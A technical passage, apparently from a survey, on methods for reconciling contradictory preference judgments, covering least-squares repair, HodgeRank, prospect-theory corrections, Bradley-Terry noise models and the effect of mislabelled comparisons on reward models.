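Least squares can change the preferences a person stated, as in the case of the official who judged nuclear waste sites. He equated one death with 20 cases of sterility, and the birth of one impaired child with two deaths but only 1.1 cases of sterility. His answers about death imply that such a birth is as bad as 40 cases of sterility, about 36 times the 1.1 he gave.

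Because these answers are ratios, an analyst would naturally take their logarithms before applying least squares. This method changes each answer by the same factor, the cube root of 36.4, or about 3.3. The repaired answers are consistent. One death is as bad as 6.0 cases of sterility, and one such birth is as bad as 0.60 deaths or 3.6 cases of sterility.

The official had said that such a birth was twice as bad as a death, but after the repair it is less bad than a death. Nothing he said supports that reversal. His two answers about sterility caused the conflict, and his comparison of a birth with a death didn't involve sterility. The calculation had no information about the cause of the conflict, so it changed that comparison as much as the other answers.

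### Changing as few answers as possible

An analyst can keep most answers unchanged and delete or reverse the rest, instead of adjusting every answer slightly. This suits answers that show only which option a person prefers, not how strongly.

Suppose an analyst wants to know how much weight an investor gives to returns relative to safety, on a scale from 0 to 1. The investor's choices between pairs of funds imply that the weight is at least 0.60, at least 0.55, at most 0.70 and at most 0.50. No number satisfies all four limits. The smallest repair is to drop the answer that implied the last limit, which leaves a range from 0.60 to 0.70. Dropping any other single limit leaves a contradiction.

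In 2003, Vincent Mousseau and colleagues developed algorithms for models that score options on several criteria. The algorithms look for small sets of answers whose removal would make the rest consistent. They can return several such sets, so the analyst can show the person different ways to resolve the contradiction instead of choosing one for her.

Bertsimas and O'Hair (2013) build the repair into the choice of the next question. Their approach draws on an older method, which Wei, Liu and Xu (2026) describe in *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility*. In the older method, the analyst starts with every set of weights the person might have and chooses each question so that the answer rules out about half of those that remain. This narrows the possibilities quickly, but it assumes that the person never makes a mistake, so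 a single wrong answer can permanently rule out the person's real weights.

Bertsimas and O'Hair give each past answer a "flip" variable, which is 0 if the answer stands and 1 if the model reverses it. The model can flip a limited number of answers, so it can still find useful questions when a few past answers conflict. The analyst has to choose the limit. If it is too low, a mistake may stay in the data, and if it is too high, the model may reverse answers that the person meant. Wei and colleagues offer a new way to choose questions, but they assume that the answers contain no errors.

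Choosing the ranking that changes the fewest answers doesn't always produce a single result. If someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, reversing any one answer restores consistency, and the three resulting rankings put A, B and C first respectively. With more options, one ranking may require fewer changes than any other. Suppose someone compares four options and every answer fits the ranking A, B, C, D except that she prefers D to A. Reversing that answer is the only single change that makes her answers consistent.

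niplav, who writes under that name on the forum LessWrong, examines this kind of repair for rankings. Finding the smallest repair is NP-hard, which means that no one knows a method that stays fast for every large set of options. Smallest repairs do have one reassuring property. If all the options can be divided into two groups so that the person prefers every option in one group to every option in the other, niplav proves that the repaired ranking keeps the groups in that order.

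Even the smallest repair can overturn answers that were consistent with each other. For example, niplav imagines someone who ranks fruit consistently and dairy products consistently, but contradicts herself about food in general. She would probably want a repair to keep her fruit and dairy rankings, but the smallest one may change them.

Counting also treats every answer as equally reliable. The investor may have thought longest about her last choice and made the others by applying a rule without much thought. The analyst would still delete the last choice, because the others outnumber it.

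### Separating a ranking from a circle

If people say how strongly they prefer one option to another, an analyst can use Hodge decomposition, which splits the answers into a part that fits a ranking and a part that forms cycles. In HodgeRank, a version niplav attributes to Jiang and colleagues, the analyst uses least squares to score the options so that the differences between scores match the stated strengths as closely as possible.

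Suppose someone prefers A to B by 2 points, B to C by 2 points, and C to A by 1 point. When she has compared every pair, an option's score is the sum of its winning margins, minus the sum of its losing margins, divided by the number of options:

- A beats B by 2 and loses to C by 1, so it scores (2 − 1)/3 = 1/3.
- B loses to A by 2 and beats C by 2, so it scores (−2 + 2)/3 = 0.
- C loses to B by 2 and beats A by 1, so it scores (−2 + 1)/3 = −1/3.

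The repaired ranking is therefore A, B, C. The table shows how each answer splits into the two parts.

| Comparison | Stated strength | Part that fits the scores | Circular part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 2 | 1/3 | 5/3 |
| B over C | 2 | 1/3 | 5/3 |
| C over A | 1 | −2/3 | 5/3 |

The circular part gives no option an advantage, because each beats the next by the same 5/3. The analyst measures its share of the answers by adding up the squared strengths. The total is 4 + 4 + 1 = 9 for the stated strengths, of which 2/3 comes from the part that fits the scores and 25/3 from the circular part. The analyst keeps the ranking and discards the circular part, which is about 93% of the total.

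An analyst who reports only the ranking hides how little of the data supports it. A high circular share, like a high consistency ratio, is a sign of a problem but doesn't identify its cause. If the person slipped on one question, the ranking may be a fair estimate of what she wants. But the tenant who always chooses the flat that is better on more criteria would give circular answers however careful she was. If she said her preferences were all equally strong, all three flats would score zero and her answers would count as entirely circular.

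The ranking also depends on how reliably people can judge the strength of their preferences. If the person had made the same choices but rated her preference for C over A at 3 points instead of 1, A would score −1/3 and C would score 1/3, which reverses the ranking.

HodgeRank is much faster than searching for the fewest answers to change, since its running time grows roughly with the cube of the number of options. But it can overturn a group of answers that were consistent with one another. In niplav's tests on small sets of options, it preserved such groups less often, on average, than changing the fewest answers did.

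### Correcting for a known bias

These calculations don't help if people err in a known direction. If nearly everyone overprices a long shot, the analyst shouldn't compromise between the price and the choice. It might be better to estimate the bias and subtract it.

In *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory to Improve the Prescriptive Use of Expected Utility*, Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001) propose repairing contradictory answers by calculation. They use prospect theory to work out the utilities behind a person's answers, then use expected utility to recommend a decision. Prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed, describes how people tend to choose between gambles. People judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, give losses more weight than gains, and treat small probabilities as larger than they are.

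Suppose a doctor wants to rate a patient's life with a chronic illness on a scale from 0 (death) to 1 (full health). An operation would either cure the patient or kill her, and the doctor asks what chance of a cure would make the operation just as good as living with the illness. She says 85%. Under expected utility theory, life with the illness then has a utility of 0.85.

But if she takes her present health as the reference point, a cure is a gain and death is a loss. With Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 estimates, she would treat an 85% chance of a gain as if it were about 65%, treat a 15% chance of a loss as if it were about 22%, and weigh the loss 2.25 times as heavily. If *u* is the utility of life with the illness, her answer means that

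0.65 × (1 − *u*) = 2.25 × 0.22 × *u*

so *u* is about 0.57, not 0.85.

The analyst can also ask which outcome, if guaranteed, would be as good as a 50–50 gamble between the best and worst outcomes. Under expected utility, that outcome has a utility of 0.50. Bleichrodt and colleagues correct it to about 0.42, a smaller change because they assume that people see every outcome in this question as a gain. The two ways of asking usually produce different utilities, but the corrections removed the discrepancy in their experiment.

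The correction can reverse a recommendation. If the operation has a 70% chance of success, its expected utility is 0.70. The patient should refuse it if living with the illness is worth 0.85, but accept it if the corrected value of 0.57 is right. She has said she would need an 85% chance, so an analyst who uses the corrected value would recommend an operation that she would turn down.

This is reasonable if her fear of loss distorted her answer, but not if she has good reason to put more weight on losing the life she has. Prospect theory can't settle which is true, because it describes how people choose without identifying which parts of the pattern are mistakes. The agreement between the corrected utilities doesn't settle it either, since it shows only that one account can explain both sets of answers. niplav cites a more general result by Mindermann and Armstrong that any action fits both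 a preference for it and a bias that causes it, so an analyst can't tell them apart from behaviour alone. The analyst has to decide what counts as a bias, and that decision is open to Oliver's objection to outsiders who label people's choices as errors.

The 1992 estimates summarize a group of students, and a particular patient may fear losses much more or much less than the students did. Bleichrodt and colleagues recommend the corrected utilities for cases where the analyst can't work through the biases with the person.

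### Changing the least settled answers most

Brown and Lindley prefer to change the least stable answers most, a rule that relies more on the person's own view of her answers. She estimates how far each answer might shift if she thought about it more, without any new information. For example, someone might give a coin a 50% chance of landing heads and Oxford a 50% chance of winning the Boat Race. More thought is unlikely to change her first answer but could easily change her second. If the two answers were part of a contradiction, the second should change more.

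They call the strain that a repair puts on the answers "tension", a term suggested by a colleague named Dawid, and they want to find the consistent set of answers with the least tension. They don't give a formula, but weighted least squares is one way to do this. Suppose the nuclear official had said that his two answers about sterility could each shift twice as far, on a logarithmic scale, as his comparison of a birth with a death. Weighted least squares would then change each of those two answers by four-ninths of the discrepancy and the comparison by one-ninth.

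| Comparison | Original answer | Equal weights | Weighted by stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| One death, in cases of sterility | 20 | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| One birth of an impaired child, in deaths | 2 | 0.60 | 1.3 |
| One birth of an impaired child, in cases of sterility | 1.1 | 3.6 | 5.4 |

With these weights, the repair keeps his view that such a birth is worse than a death. It still doesn't show that he had two effects of sterility in mind, but it makes most of the change where the problem was.

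Brown and Lindley recognize that the method is unfinished. They can't say how much reflection, or what kind, the person should imagine. If she imagines reflecting until her answers no longer conflict, she has to predict the reconciliation that the method is supposed to produce. They also find that the best repair may depend on which judgment the analyst most wants to get right, so a set of answers repaired for one decision may not be the best set for another.

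Her estimates of how far her answers might shift may need reconciling too. Brown and Lindley hope that each further layer of judgments would affect the final answer less, so the analyst could safely stop after one or two, but they have not shown that it would. They object to ordinary least squares but concede that a mechanical fit of that kind may be the most immediately useful method because it is simple to apply.

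## Comparison models that treat contradictions as noise

An analyst can keep all the answers as given and fit a noise model, which means finding the consistent preference that makes those answers, contradictions included, most probable. AI developers rely on such models because they may have more than a hundred thousand comparisons from people they can't easily question again.

### From scores to probabilities

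In the most common models, each option has a fixed score *V* for how much the client values it, and a random error ε shifts that score in each comparison. She chooses A over B if

*V*(A) + ε(A) > *V*(B) + ε(B)

How often that happens depends on the distribution of the errors. Chen and Liu use the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve in which an error falls below *x* with probability exp(−exp(−*x*)). Let *g* be the gap between the scores, *V*(A) − *V*(B). If the error on A is *x*, the client picks A whenever the error on B is below *g* + *x*. Averaging that probability over all values of *x* gives

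P(A over B) = ∫ exp(−exp(−(*g* + *x*))) · exp(−*x*) · exp(−exp(−*x*)) d*x*

Substituting *t* = exp(−*x*) reduces this to the integral of exp(−*t*(1 + exp(−*g*))) from zero to infinity, which equals

P(A over B) = 1/(1 + exp(−*g*))

In the Bradley-Terry model, the chance of choosing A over B depends on how far A's score exceeds B's. A gap of 0 gives a 50% chance of choosing A, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%.

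Only the gaps between scores affect the probabilities, so the analyst can add the same number to every score without changing any probability. The gaps are measured relative to the size of the errors, so if the client becomes twice as erratic, every gap halves, although her ranking stays the same. A small gap can therefore mean that she values two options almost equally or that she answers carelessly. Chen and Liu separate these possibilities for gambles by fixing the utility of the worst outcome at 0 and the best at 1, which lets them estimate the size of the errors.

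The psychologist Louis Thurstone had proposed a version in 1927 in which the errors follow a normal distribution. The chance of choosing A is then Φ(*g*/*s*), where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal distribution below *x* and *s* is the standard deviation of the difference between the two errors. A simpler model drops the scores and assumes that the client picks the worse option with the same probability *e* in every comparison. The table shows how often she picks the better option under each model, if she does so 75% of the time when the gap is one unit.

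| Gap | Bradley-Terry | Thurstone | Constant error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half a unit | 63% | 63% | 75% |
| 1 unit | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 units | 90% | 91% | 75% |
| 3 units | 96.4% | 97.8% | 75% |
| 5 units | 99.6% | 99.96% | 75% |

The Bradley-Terry and Thurstone models differ noticeably only when the gap in value between two options is large. At a gap of five units, the probability of a mistaken answer is about 1 in 244 under Bradley-Terry and about 1 in 2,700 under Thurstone's model, so a single mistake on an easy question can distort a Thurstone fit more.

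Under a constant error rate, mistakes are as likely on easy questions as on hard ones. Spicer and colleagues found that people choose more consistently between gambles that are far apart in value, which counts against a constant rate. But people also misread questions and press the wrong button, which can happen however far apart the options are.

### Training a reward model

To fit the scores, the analyst multiplies together the probabilities of all the answers the client gave:

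*L* = product over all answers of 1/(1 + exp(−(*V*(chosen) − *V*(rejected))))

The best-fitting scores are those that make this product, the likelihood, as large as possible.

AI developers can't fit a separate score for every option, because a language model can write endlessly many different answers. Instead they train a neural network, the reward model, to calculate a score *r* from the text of a prompt and an answer. For each labelled pair, the loss is

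−log σ(*r*(chosen) − *r*(rejected)), where σ(*g*) = 1/(1 + exp(−*g*))

Training adjusts the network in small steps to lower the average loss, which is the same as raising the likelihood. Each label raises the chosen answer's score relative to the rejected one's, in proportion to the probability that the current model gives to the opposite label. That probability is about 0.05 if the model already scores the chosen answer 3 points higher, and about 0.95 if it scores it 3 points lower. Labels that contradict the model therefore have the largest individual effect, but many labels that agree with it can outweigh them.

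*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano and colleagues, 2017), an early and influential study, allowed for slips by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time. This changes the predicted probability of a choice from σ(*g*) to 0.05 + 0.9σ(*g*). Since a random answer is wrong half the time, the assumption adds a constant error rate of 5% to the Bradley-Terry model. It also limits the effect of a slip on an easy question. If someone picks an answer that scores 5 points less than the alternative, the gradient from that label is only about a ninth as large as it would be without the allowance.

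The formula now in standard use makes no such allowance. Wu trained his reward models with TRL, an open-source library that uses the plain Bradley-Terry loss. He also notes that the standard method treats annotators as interchangeable, so developers need only one label for each pair. Annotators then have little chance to contradict themselves on the same question. The contradictions are between labels on similar pairs, and training averages them out without anyone having to look at them.

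When the labels come from many people, the error term also has to account for their disagreements. Chen and Liu note that the scores can then represent what people have in common and the errors their differences. If 60% of annotators prefer a short answer and 40% prefer a long one, the model fits a gap of about 0.4 between the two answers' scores, the same gap it would fit for one person who chose the short answer 60% of the time.

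### A circle in thirty answers

Suppose a client compares each pair of three options ten times. She picks A over B seven times, B over C seven times, and C over A six times. Her majority choices form a circle, but the Bradley-Terry model still ranks A first, B second and C third, with scores of about 0.13, 0 and −0.13.

| Comparison | Her answers | Bradley-Terry fit | Constant-error fit |
|---|---|---|---|
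| A over B | 70% | 53% | 60% |
| B over C | 70% | 53% | 60% |
| A over C | 40% | 57% | 60% |

The model gives A a 57% chance of beating C, although the client picked C more often, because the gap between A and C must equal the gap from A to B plus the gap from B to C. Her answers on A and B alone suggest that A scores 0.85 points above B, and her answers on B and C alone suggest that B scores 0.85 points above C. Together these would put A 1.7 points above C, for an 84% chance of beating it, but her answers on A and C put C 0.4 points above A. No three scores can match all three gaps, so the fitted scores are a compromise.

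In the Bradley-Terry model, the compromise follows a simple rule. Each option's expected number of wins must equal its actual number. A won 11 of its 20 comparisons (7 against B and 4 against C), B won 10 and C won 9. If the scores are *t*, 0 and −*t*, the condition for A is

10σ(*t*) + 10σ(2*t*) = 11

The solution is *t* ≈ 0.134. C won the direct contest, but A won more comparisons overall.

Given how often the client compared each pair, the scores depend only on these totals. Suppose another client splits her answers evenly between A and B and between B and C, and picks A over C six times out of ten. Her answers contain no circle, but her totals are also 11, 10 and 9, so she gets the same scores. The analyst can't tell from the scores alone whether a client chooses in a circle or is nearly indifferent. Collecting 100 answers per pair in the same proportions wouldn't help, because the scores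 would stay the same and the analyst would only become more certain of them.

The constant-error model, which assumes every answer is equally likely to be wrong, gives the same ranking. The ranking A, B, C contradicts 12 of the 30 answers, fewer than any other ranking, so the estimated error rate is 40%. One repair analysts use is to find the ranking that changes the fewest answers, and under this model that is also the most probable ranking.

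Overruling the client's direct answers can be an advantage, because those answers may be due to chance. If she had a 57% chance of picking A over C each time, she would still pick C at least six times out of ten in about 23% of cases. Ten answers are weak evidence on their own, and the model also uses the other twenty. This helps more when there are fewer answers for each pair. With 50 options there are 1,225 pairs, and the model can rank options that the client never compared. Reward models routinely score answers that nobody has compared.

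This is a disadvantage if the client has a reason to prefer C when the alternative is A, as does the tenant who always takes the flat that is better in more respects. An agent who used the fitted scores to choose between A and C for the client would pick A, which she usually rejected in favour of C.

### Losing confidence instead of failing

A maximum-likelihood fit gives a single set of scores. A Bayesian analyst instead assigns a probability to every preference the client might have and updates these probabilities after each answer. Suppose the analyst starts with even odds on whether the client prefers A or B and thinks she reports her preference correctly 75% of the time. Each time she picks A, the odds that she prefers it triple. After she picks A three times, the odds are 27 to 1, a probability of about 96%. If she then picks B, they fall to 9 to 1, or 90%.

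The contradictory answer only makes the analyst somewhat less confident. If the analyst had treated answers as strict constraints, the first answer would have ruled out a preference for B, and the fourth would have ruled out the only possibility left.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Construction*, compared the two approaches on simulated clients. They used eight real sets of 14 to 118 options, including cities and British universities. They gave each client a value function, a formula that adds up an option's scores on several criteria, and generated 20 to 80 comparisons from it. They then reversed up to 30% of the comparisons, choosing the pairs that were closest in value.

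Their Bayesian method used the Bradley-Terry formula to update the probability of each possible value function. The other method turned the answers into constraints and used Mousseau and colleagues' algorithm to remove conflicting answers. The table shows the share of pairs that each method ordered correctly, averaged over the eight sets.

| Answers reversed | Bayesian method | Constraint method |
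|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3% | 92.8% |
| 10% | 91.4% | 91.2% |
| 20% | 90.3% | 89.0% |
| 30% | 88.8% | 86.3% |

The constraint method was slightly better when every answer was correct, since a correct answer can safely rule out whatever conflicts with it. The Bayesian method did better as errors became more common, though its average lead was only about 2.5 points when 30% of the answers were wrong. The lead was largest, at almost 6 points, in the set with 14 options. In two sets, the constraint method did slightly worse with 80 comparisons than with 60, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the additional wrong answers among the extra comparisons.

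In *Bayesian Deck-of-cards-based Ordinal Regression with Sequential Preference Elicitation*, Grillo and Zappalà (2026) let simulated clients also show how strong their preferences were. In each session, a client ranked three to five options and placed blank cards between neighbouring ones, with more cards for a bigger difference. Grillo and Zappalà added Thurstone-style errors to each option's value before the ranking. At the highest error level, about 30% of the comparisons between neighbours were reversed.

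The tests covered 768 combinations of settings, varying the number of options, criteria and sessions as well as the amount of error. The most accurate method put 87% of pairs in the right order when there were no errors and 82% at the highest error level. The share of options in exactly the right place fell further, from 25% to 17%. This method keeps only the most probable value function, so it lacks the measure of confidence that a full Bayesian analysis provides. The full analysis was less accurate, putting 80.5% of pairs in the right order across all settings, compared with 84.6% for the simpler method.

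The simulations are also relevant to deciding how to question an inconsistent client. Asking her to rank more options at once yields more comparisons, but it also puts options of similar value next to each other, which makes reversals more common. Grillo and Zappalà found that several short sessions worked better than fewer long ones even at the lowest level of error they added.

They also prove that after enough sessions, however contradictory the answers are, the full Bayesian method predicts a client's next answers, on average, almost as well as the best single value function chosen in hindsight. This guarantee is less reassuring for a client who chooses in a circle, because even the best single value function may predict badly. In the example with thirty answers, the best-fitting scores put A ahead of C, but the client picked C over A six times out of ten.

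Both studies start from a true, consistent value function and add errors to it. They can therefore measure how well a method recovers that function, but not whether real clients have one. Wang and colleagues' title refers to the analyst constructing a model, not to people constructing preferences as they answer, as Slovic argues they do. Wang and colleagues assume that the client's preferences stay stable. In both studies, the errors fall mainly on close comparisons, as the methods assume, and neither study tested a bias such as overpricing long shots.

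### What wrong labels do to a reward model

Wu measured the effect of wrong labels by adding them to HH-RLHF, a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic in which annotators picked the better of two replies in a conversation with an AI assistant. He swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels on a random 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the 160,800 training pairs. He trained two reward models on the results, DeBERTa-v3-base (86 million parameters) and Gemma-2-2B (2 billion), and tested them on 8,552 pairs whose labels he had not changed.

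Wu measured pairwise accuracy and reward margin. Accuracy is the share of test pairs in which the model gives the higher score to the reply that annotators chose. The margin is the average amount by which the chosen reply outscores the other. From a curve fitted to the results, Wu estimates that the margin halves for DeBERTa when 16.3% of labels are swapped and for Gemma when 32.6% are. Accuracy hardly changed at first. For DeBERTa, it fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels swapped, 2.5 points with 20% and 4.5 points with 30%. It fell to the level of guessing, a drop of 17.4 points, only at 50%, where the labels carry no information.

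The Bradley-Terry formula explains much of this difference. If annotators prefer one reply to another 90% of the time, the gap between their scores should be 2.2. Swapping 16% of the labels at random lowers that rate to about 77% and the gap to 1.2, but the same reply stays ahead. A smaller gap is partly the right response to less reliable labels, and it is harmless by itself if a developer only needs to know which reply is better.

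Other results suggest that swapping labels did damage that the accuracy figures didn't show. With 30% of labels swapped, DeBERTa ordered about 20% of test pairs differently from the model trained on the original labels. It also relied more on length, since the correlation between a reply's length and its score rose from 0.16 to 0.29. Wu then used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 replies to each of 200 prompts, and scored the picks with the model trained on the original labels. The benefit of picking shrank as he swapped more labels and vanished at 50%. Yet each model's own scores for its picks kept rising as the number of replies grew, so a developer who watched only those scores would have seen steady improvement.

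Statistical tests detected even the 10% swap, but they required either several trained models or a reference model known to be clean, which developers do not normally have.

Anthropic's researchers agreed with the annotators' original labels only about 63% of the time, from which Wu infers that 10–15% of the labels were already wrong. If researchers and annotators erred independently at the same constant rate, 63% agreement would imply an error rate of nearly 25%. Some of the disagreement may also reflect differences in taste rather than errors.

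When Wu swapped the labels on the 30% of pairs with the largest margins, the models kept most of what they had learned, but they lost nearly all of it when he swapped the 30% with the smallest margins. In the second case, DeBERTa ordered 40% of test pairs differently from the model trained on the original labels, almost as many as when he swapped half of all labels at random (44%). Wu thinks real errors are most likely in close pairs, because choice blindness is more common when preferences are weak.

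This seems to conflict with the simulations by Wang and colleagues, in which reversing the closest pairs did little harm. A likely reason is that their simulated clients had simple value functions, which the clear comparisons were enough to determine. A reward model has far more to learn, and close pairs may be its main source of information about what makes one good reply slightly better than another. Wu's test also introduced more errors than ordinary wavering would, because he reversed all the closest pairs, whereas an annotator who can barely tell two replies apart should pick the better one about half the time.

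### Correcting the loss

Developers who expect wrong labels can change the loss to allow for them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a correction for direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The correction assumes that every label has the same probability *e* of being the wrong way round. If ℓ is the usual loss for the label as given and ℓ′ is the loss for the opposite label, the corrected loss is

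[(1 − *e*)ℓ − *e*ℓ′]/(1 − 2*e*)

With *e* at 20%, this comes to 1.33ℓ − 0.33ℓ′. Let *a* be the loss for the true label of some pair and *b* the loss for the false one. The result is 1.33*a* − 0.33*b* when the label is right, which happens 80% of the time, and 1.33*b* − 0.33*a* when it is wrong. In the weighted average, *b* cancels, leaving exactly *a*. Over many pairs, the developer gets the loss that perfect labels would have given.

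However, the correction makes each wrong label more harmful. With the Bradley-Terry loss, it adds *e*/(1 − 2*e*) to the pull of every label, right or wrong. At an error rate of 20%, this adds one-third of a point. The method works only because right labels outnumber wrong ones. Christiano and colleagues' allowance for random answers also assumes a constant error rate, but it weakens the pull of labels that contradict a confident model.

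The developer also has to know *e*. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suggests that *e* is between 5% and 20% in most real annotation. A developer who assumes 20% when the true rate is 10% will push the scores further apart than people's preferences justify. The formula can't be used at 50%, because it would divide by zero.

Some developers ask annotators how much better one answer is, and a constant chance of reversal doesn't describe the errors in these labels well. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) points out that an annotator can put two answers in the right order but misreport the size of the difference, for example by calling an answer "much better" when she finds it only slightly better. But a model trained on graded labels also learns to make less confident predictions when a preference is slight.

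A constant error rate also fails if some questions confuse people more than others. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, argue that this is typical, because complex or ambiguous prompts produce more disagreement. The Bradley-Terry model allows for more errors when two answers have close scores, but it doesn't account for the extra errors people make on a confusing prompt when one answer is far better than the other.

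Pan and colleagues' own method applies to ratings of single answers, not to comparisons. It matches each human rating with one of the reward model's scores, and a match gets a higher penalty if the two texts differ in meaning or the rating differs from the score. The developer has to guess in advance what fraction of the ratings to trust, and training ignores the ratings whose matches would have the highest penalties. They report that this beat existing methods on several benchmarks. The method makes a different assumption, that a wrong rating will stand out from the ratings of similar texts.

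Pan and colleagues also used the program Cleanlab to flag suspicious labels in five public datasets. It flagged 1.4% of the labels in PKU-SafeRLHF, 3.6% in HelpSteer, 6.1% in UltraFeedback, 39% in HH-RLHF and 48% in SHP. The two highest figures seem too high to be error rates. If 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF were wrong at random, even a perfect reward model would match only 61% of them, but the DeBERTa model that Wu trained on the original labels matched more than 65%.

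Pan and colleagues' counting method may explain part of the excess. They list 321,600 labels for HH-RLHF, exactly twice the number of training pairs, which suggests that they labelled each answer separately. A poor answer that beat a worse one would then have a favourable label and look like a mistake. A label may also look wrong because the annotator wanted something that most others did not, and a method that discards unusual ratings would discard that label too.

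## How to tell random error from a settled preference

A noise model produces scores from any set of answers, however contradictory, so the scores don't show whether the contradictions were errors. To find out, an analyst has to look at the pattern of contradictions. If a client errs at random, she should sometimes change her answer when the analyst repeats a question. Her errors should also be most common when two options are close in value, and they should have no consistent direction. If she has a settled preference that the model can't express, she should repeat the same contradiction, in the same direction, even when the options are far apart in value.

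### Testing a circle

Suppose a client compares each pair of three options ten times. She picks A over B seven times, B over C seven times and C over A seven times. Each option wins 10 of its 20 comparisons, so the Bradley-Terry model gives all three the same score and predicts an even split on every pair. The analyst can compare that fit with a model that gives each pair its own probability, here 70%. The log-likelihoods are:

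- equal scores: 30 ln 0.5 = −20.8
- a separate probability for each pair: 21 ln 0.7 + 9 ln 0.3 = −18.3

The likelihood-ratio statistic is twice the difference in log-likelihood, or about 4.9. The freer model fits three probabilities and Bradley-Terry fits two gaps between scores, which leaves one degree of freedom. If Bradley-Terry were right, a statistic at least this large would occur about 3% of the time, so the analyst would reject Bradley-Terry by the usual 5% standard.

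The evidence is still thin. If the client had picked C over A six times instead of seven, the statistic would be 3.4 and the probability about 6%. Even if her preferences really are circular and she follows them 70% of the time on each pair, a test with ten answers per pair would miss the pattern about 40% of the time. To detect it 90% of the time, the analyst would need a little over 20 answers per pair. The calculation also assumes that her answers are independent. If she remembers and repeats her earlier answers, ten may provide little more information than one.

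The direction of the circles also helps tell random error from a settled preference. Under Bradley-Terry, the odds of choosing A over B are exp(*V*(A) − *V*(B)). If you multiply the odds for A over B, B over C and C over A, the scores cancel and the product is 1. A client who fits the model is therefore equally likely to go round the circle in either direction, whatever her scores. The client in the example, by contrast, should complete the circle in her usual direction in 34% of rounds of the three questions and in the opposite direction in 3%.

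With one answer per pair, the test has almost no power. Someone who is indifferent between the three options, and in effect tosses a coin each time, produces a circle in 25% of cases. The client with the 70% pattern produces one in 37%, so a single circle does little to distinguish the two. The standard formula gives a statistic of 4.2 and a probability of about 4%, but it holds only for large numbers of answers, and the true probability is 25%.

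Preference datasets usually have only one label per pair, and the three labels in a circle may come from three different annotators. In that case, developers can't tell from the labels whether any annotator has a settled pattern of preferences that the Bradley-Terry model leaves out.

### Whether errors cluster on close choices

An analyst who has asked each question only once can still check whether the odd answers occur in close comparisons. Amster, Akirav and colleagues did this in *How Do People Evaluate Non-Ideal Budgets?* with people recruited from an Israeli internet panel. Participants first said how they would divide a public budget, for example between government ministries. They then saw pairs of budgets, both different from their ideal, and chose one from each pair.

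In one poll, 84 people answered ten questions, each a choice between two budgets. One budget lay on the straight line from the other to the person's ideal, between 10% and 90% of the way along. Someone who wants to get closer to her ideal should always pick that budget, and 40 people did. Another 23 did so in all but one question. The researchers then excused any exception in which the better budget was no more than 20% of the way along, since two budgets that close are hard to tell apart. That made only ten more people fully consistent.

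In another poll, one budget in each pair was at least as close to the ideal on every item and closer on at least one. Of 87 people, 66 always chose the closer budget, and a similar allowance for close pairs added only three people. Amster and colleagues conclude that the closeness of the pairs explains few of the deviations and that a constant error rate describes them better.

The allowance was fairly narrow, because in the first poll it covered only the two closest questions out of ten. Closeness also had some effect, since people chose the better budget 77% of the time on the closest question and about 89% of the time on the rest. But Bradley-Terry predicts that accuracy will also improve across those other questions as the budgets move further apart, and the researchers saw no clear improvement.

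This differs from what Spicer and colleagues found with gambles, where people chose more consistently when the options were further apart in value. But Spicer and colleagues checked whether people repeated their own choices, while Amster and colleagues checked whether people followed a rule that the researchers had assumed. A deviation from that rule could be a slip or a preference that the rule leaves out.

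A further poll suggests that some deviations were not slips. In it, 76 people compared every pair within four sets of three budgets, and only seven of them (9%) ever chose in a circle, preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. In the first poll, people had departed from the rule in 12% of their answers. If those had all been slips, and people had slipped as often in this poll, about 36% of them would have chosen in a circle at least once. The comparison is rough because the participants were different and the budgets in this poll were far apart.

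The clearest settled pattern came from 31 people whose ideal budget gave equal amounts to two items. They answered ten questions about whether they would rather raise the first item and cut the second by the same amount, or the reverse. Many theories of budget voting count only the size of each change, which implies that these people should be indifferent. An indifferent person answering at random would have a 1 in 512 chance of favouring the same item all ten times. Thirteen of the 31 did so, yet a noise model built on those theories would treat their answers as random.

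All of these figures exclude people who failed an attention check, which asked them to choose between their own ideal budget and another one. The paper's abstract and main text give different totals, but on either count more than a third of the responses failed. Random error is probably much more common among unscreened people.

### When the model is wrong and the client is not

The thirteen people with a favourite item did nothing inconsistent. Their answers look random only to an analyst who uses the wrong formula. Zhang, Delage and Xu (2026), in *Adaptive Preference Elicitation in Preference Robust CPT-Based Shortfall*, consider this problem for financial risks. Their method uses prospect theory, and they separate three ways in which a client's answers can fail to fit it, each with its own remedy:

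- **Errors of evaluation.** The value the model gives to a gamble may be slightly off. The analyst accepts an answer even if the chosen gamble scores a little lower than the other, and sets a limit on the total shortfall across all the answers.
- **Errors of perception.** The client may take a payoff to be larger or smaller than it is. The analyst sets bounds on how far she could misread it and loosens each constraint to match.
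- **Wrong responses.** The client may pick the option she does not want. The analyst lets the model reverse up to a fixed share of her answers.

Zhang and colleagues then give an example in which the client makes none of these errors. She follows prospect theory exactly, but the analyst assumes expected utility. Taking one unit in their example as $100, she chooses between a sure $1 and a gamble with a 60% chance of losing $15 and a 40% chance of winning $25. Under her value function and probability weights, the gamble is worth 0.0046 more than the sure dollar, so she takes it. The analyst concludes that her utilities must make the gamble worth at least as much as the sure dollar. This rules out her actual value function, because without the probability weights it makes the gamble worth 0.0052 less.

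Several answers of this kind can be impossible to fit with any utility function, as the Allais choices show. Suppose someone values $5 million at 1.25 times as much as $1 million, assigns zero value to getting nothing, and weights probabilities according to Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 estimates. She then gives a 10% chance a weight of 0.186, an 11% chance a weight of 0.195 and a 99% chance a weight of 0.912. In prospect theory, the weight on the $1 million in gamble B is the difference between the weights for 99% and 10%.

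| Gamble | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| A: a certain $1 million | 1 | 1.00 |
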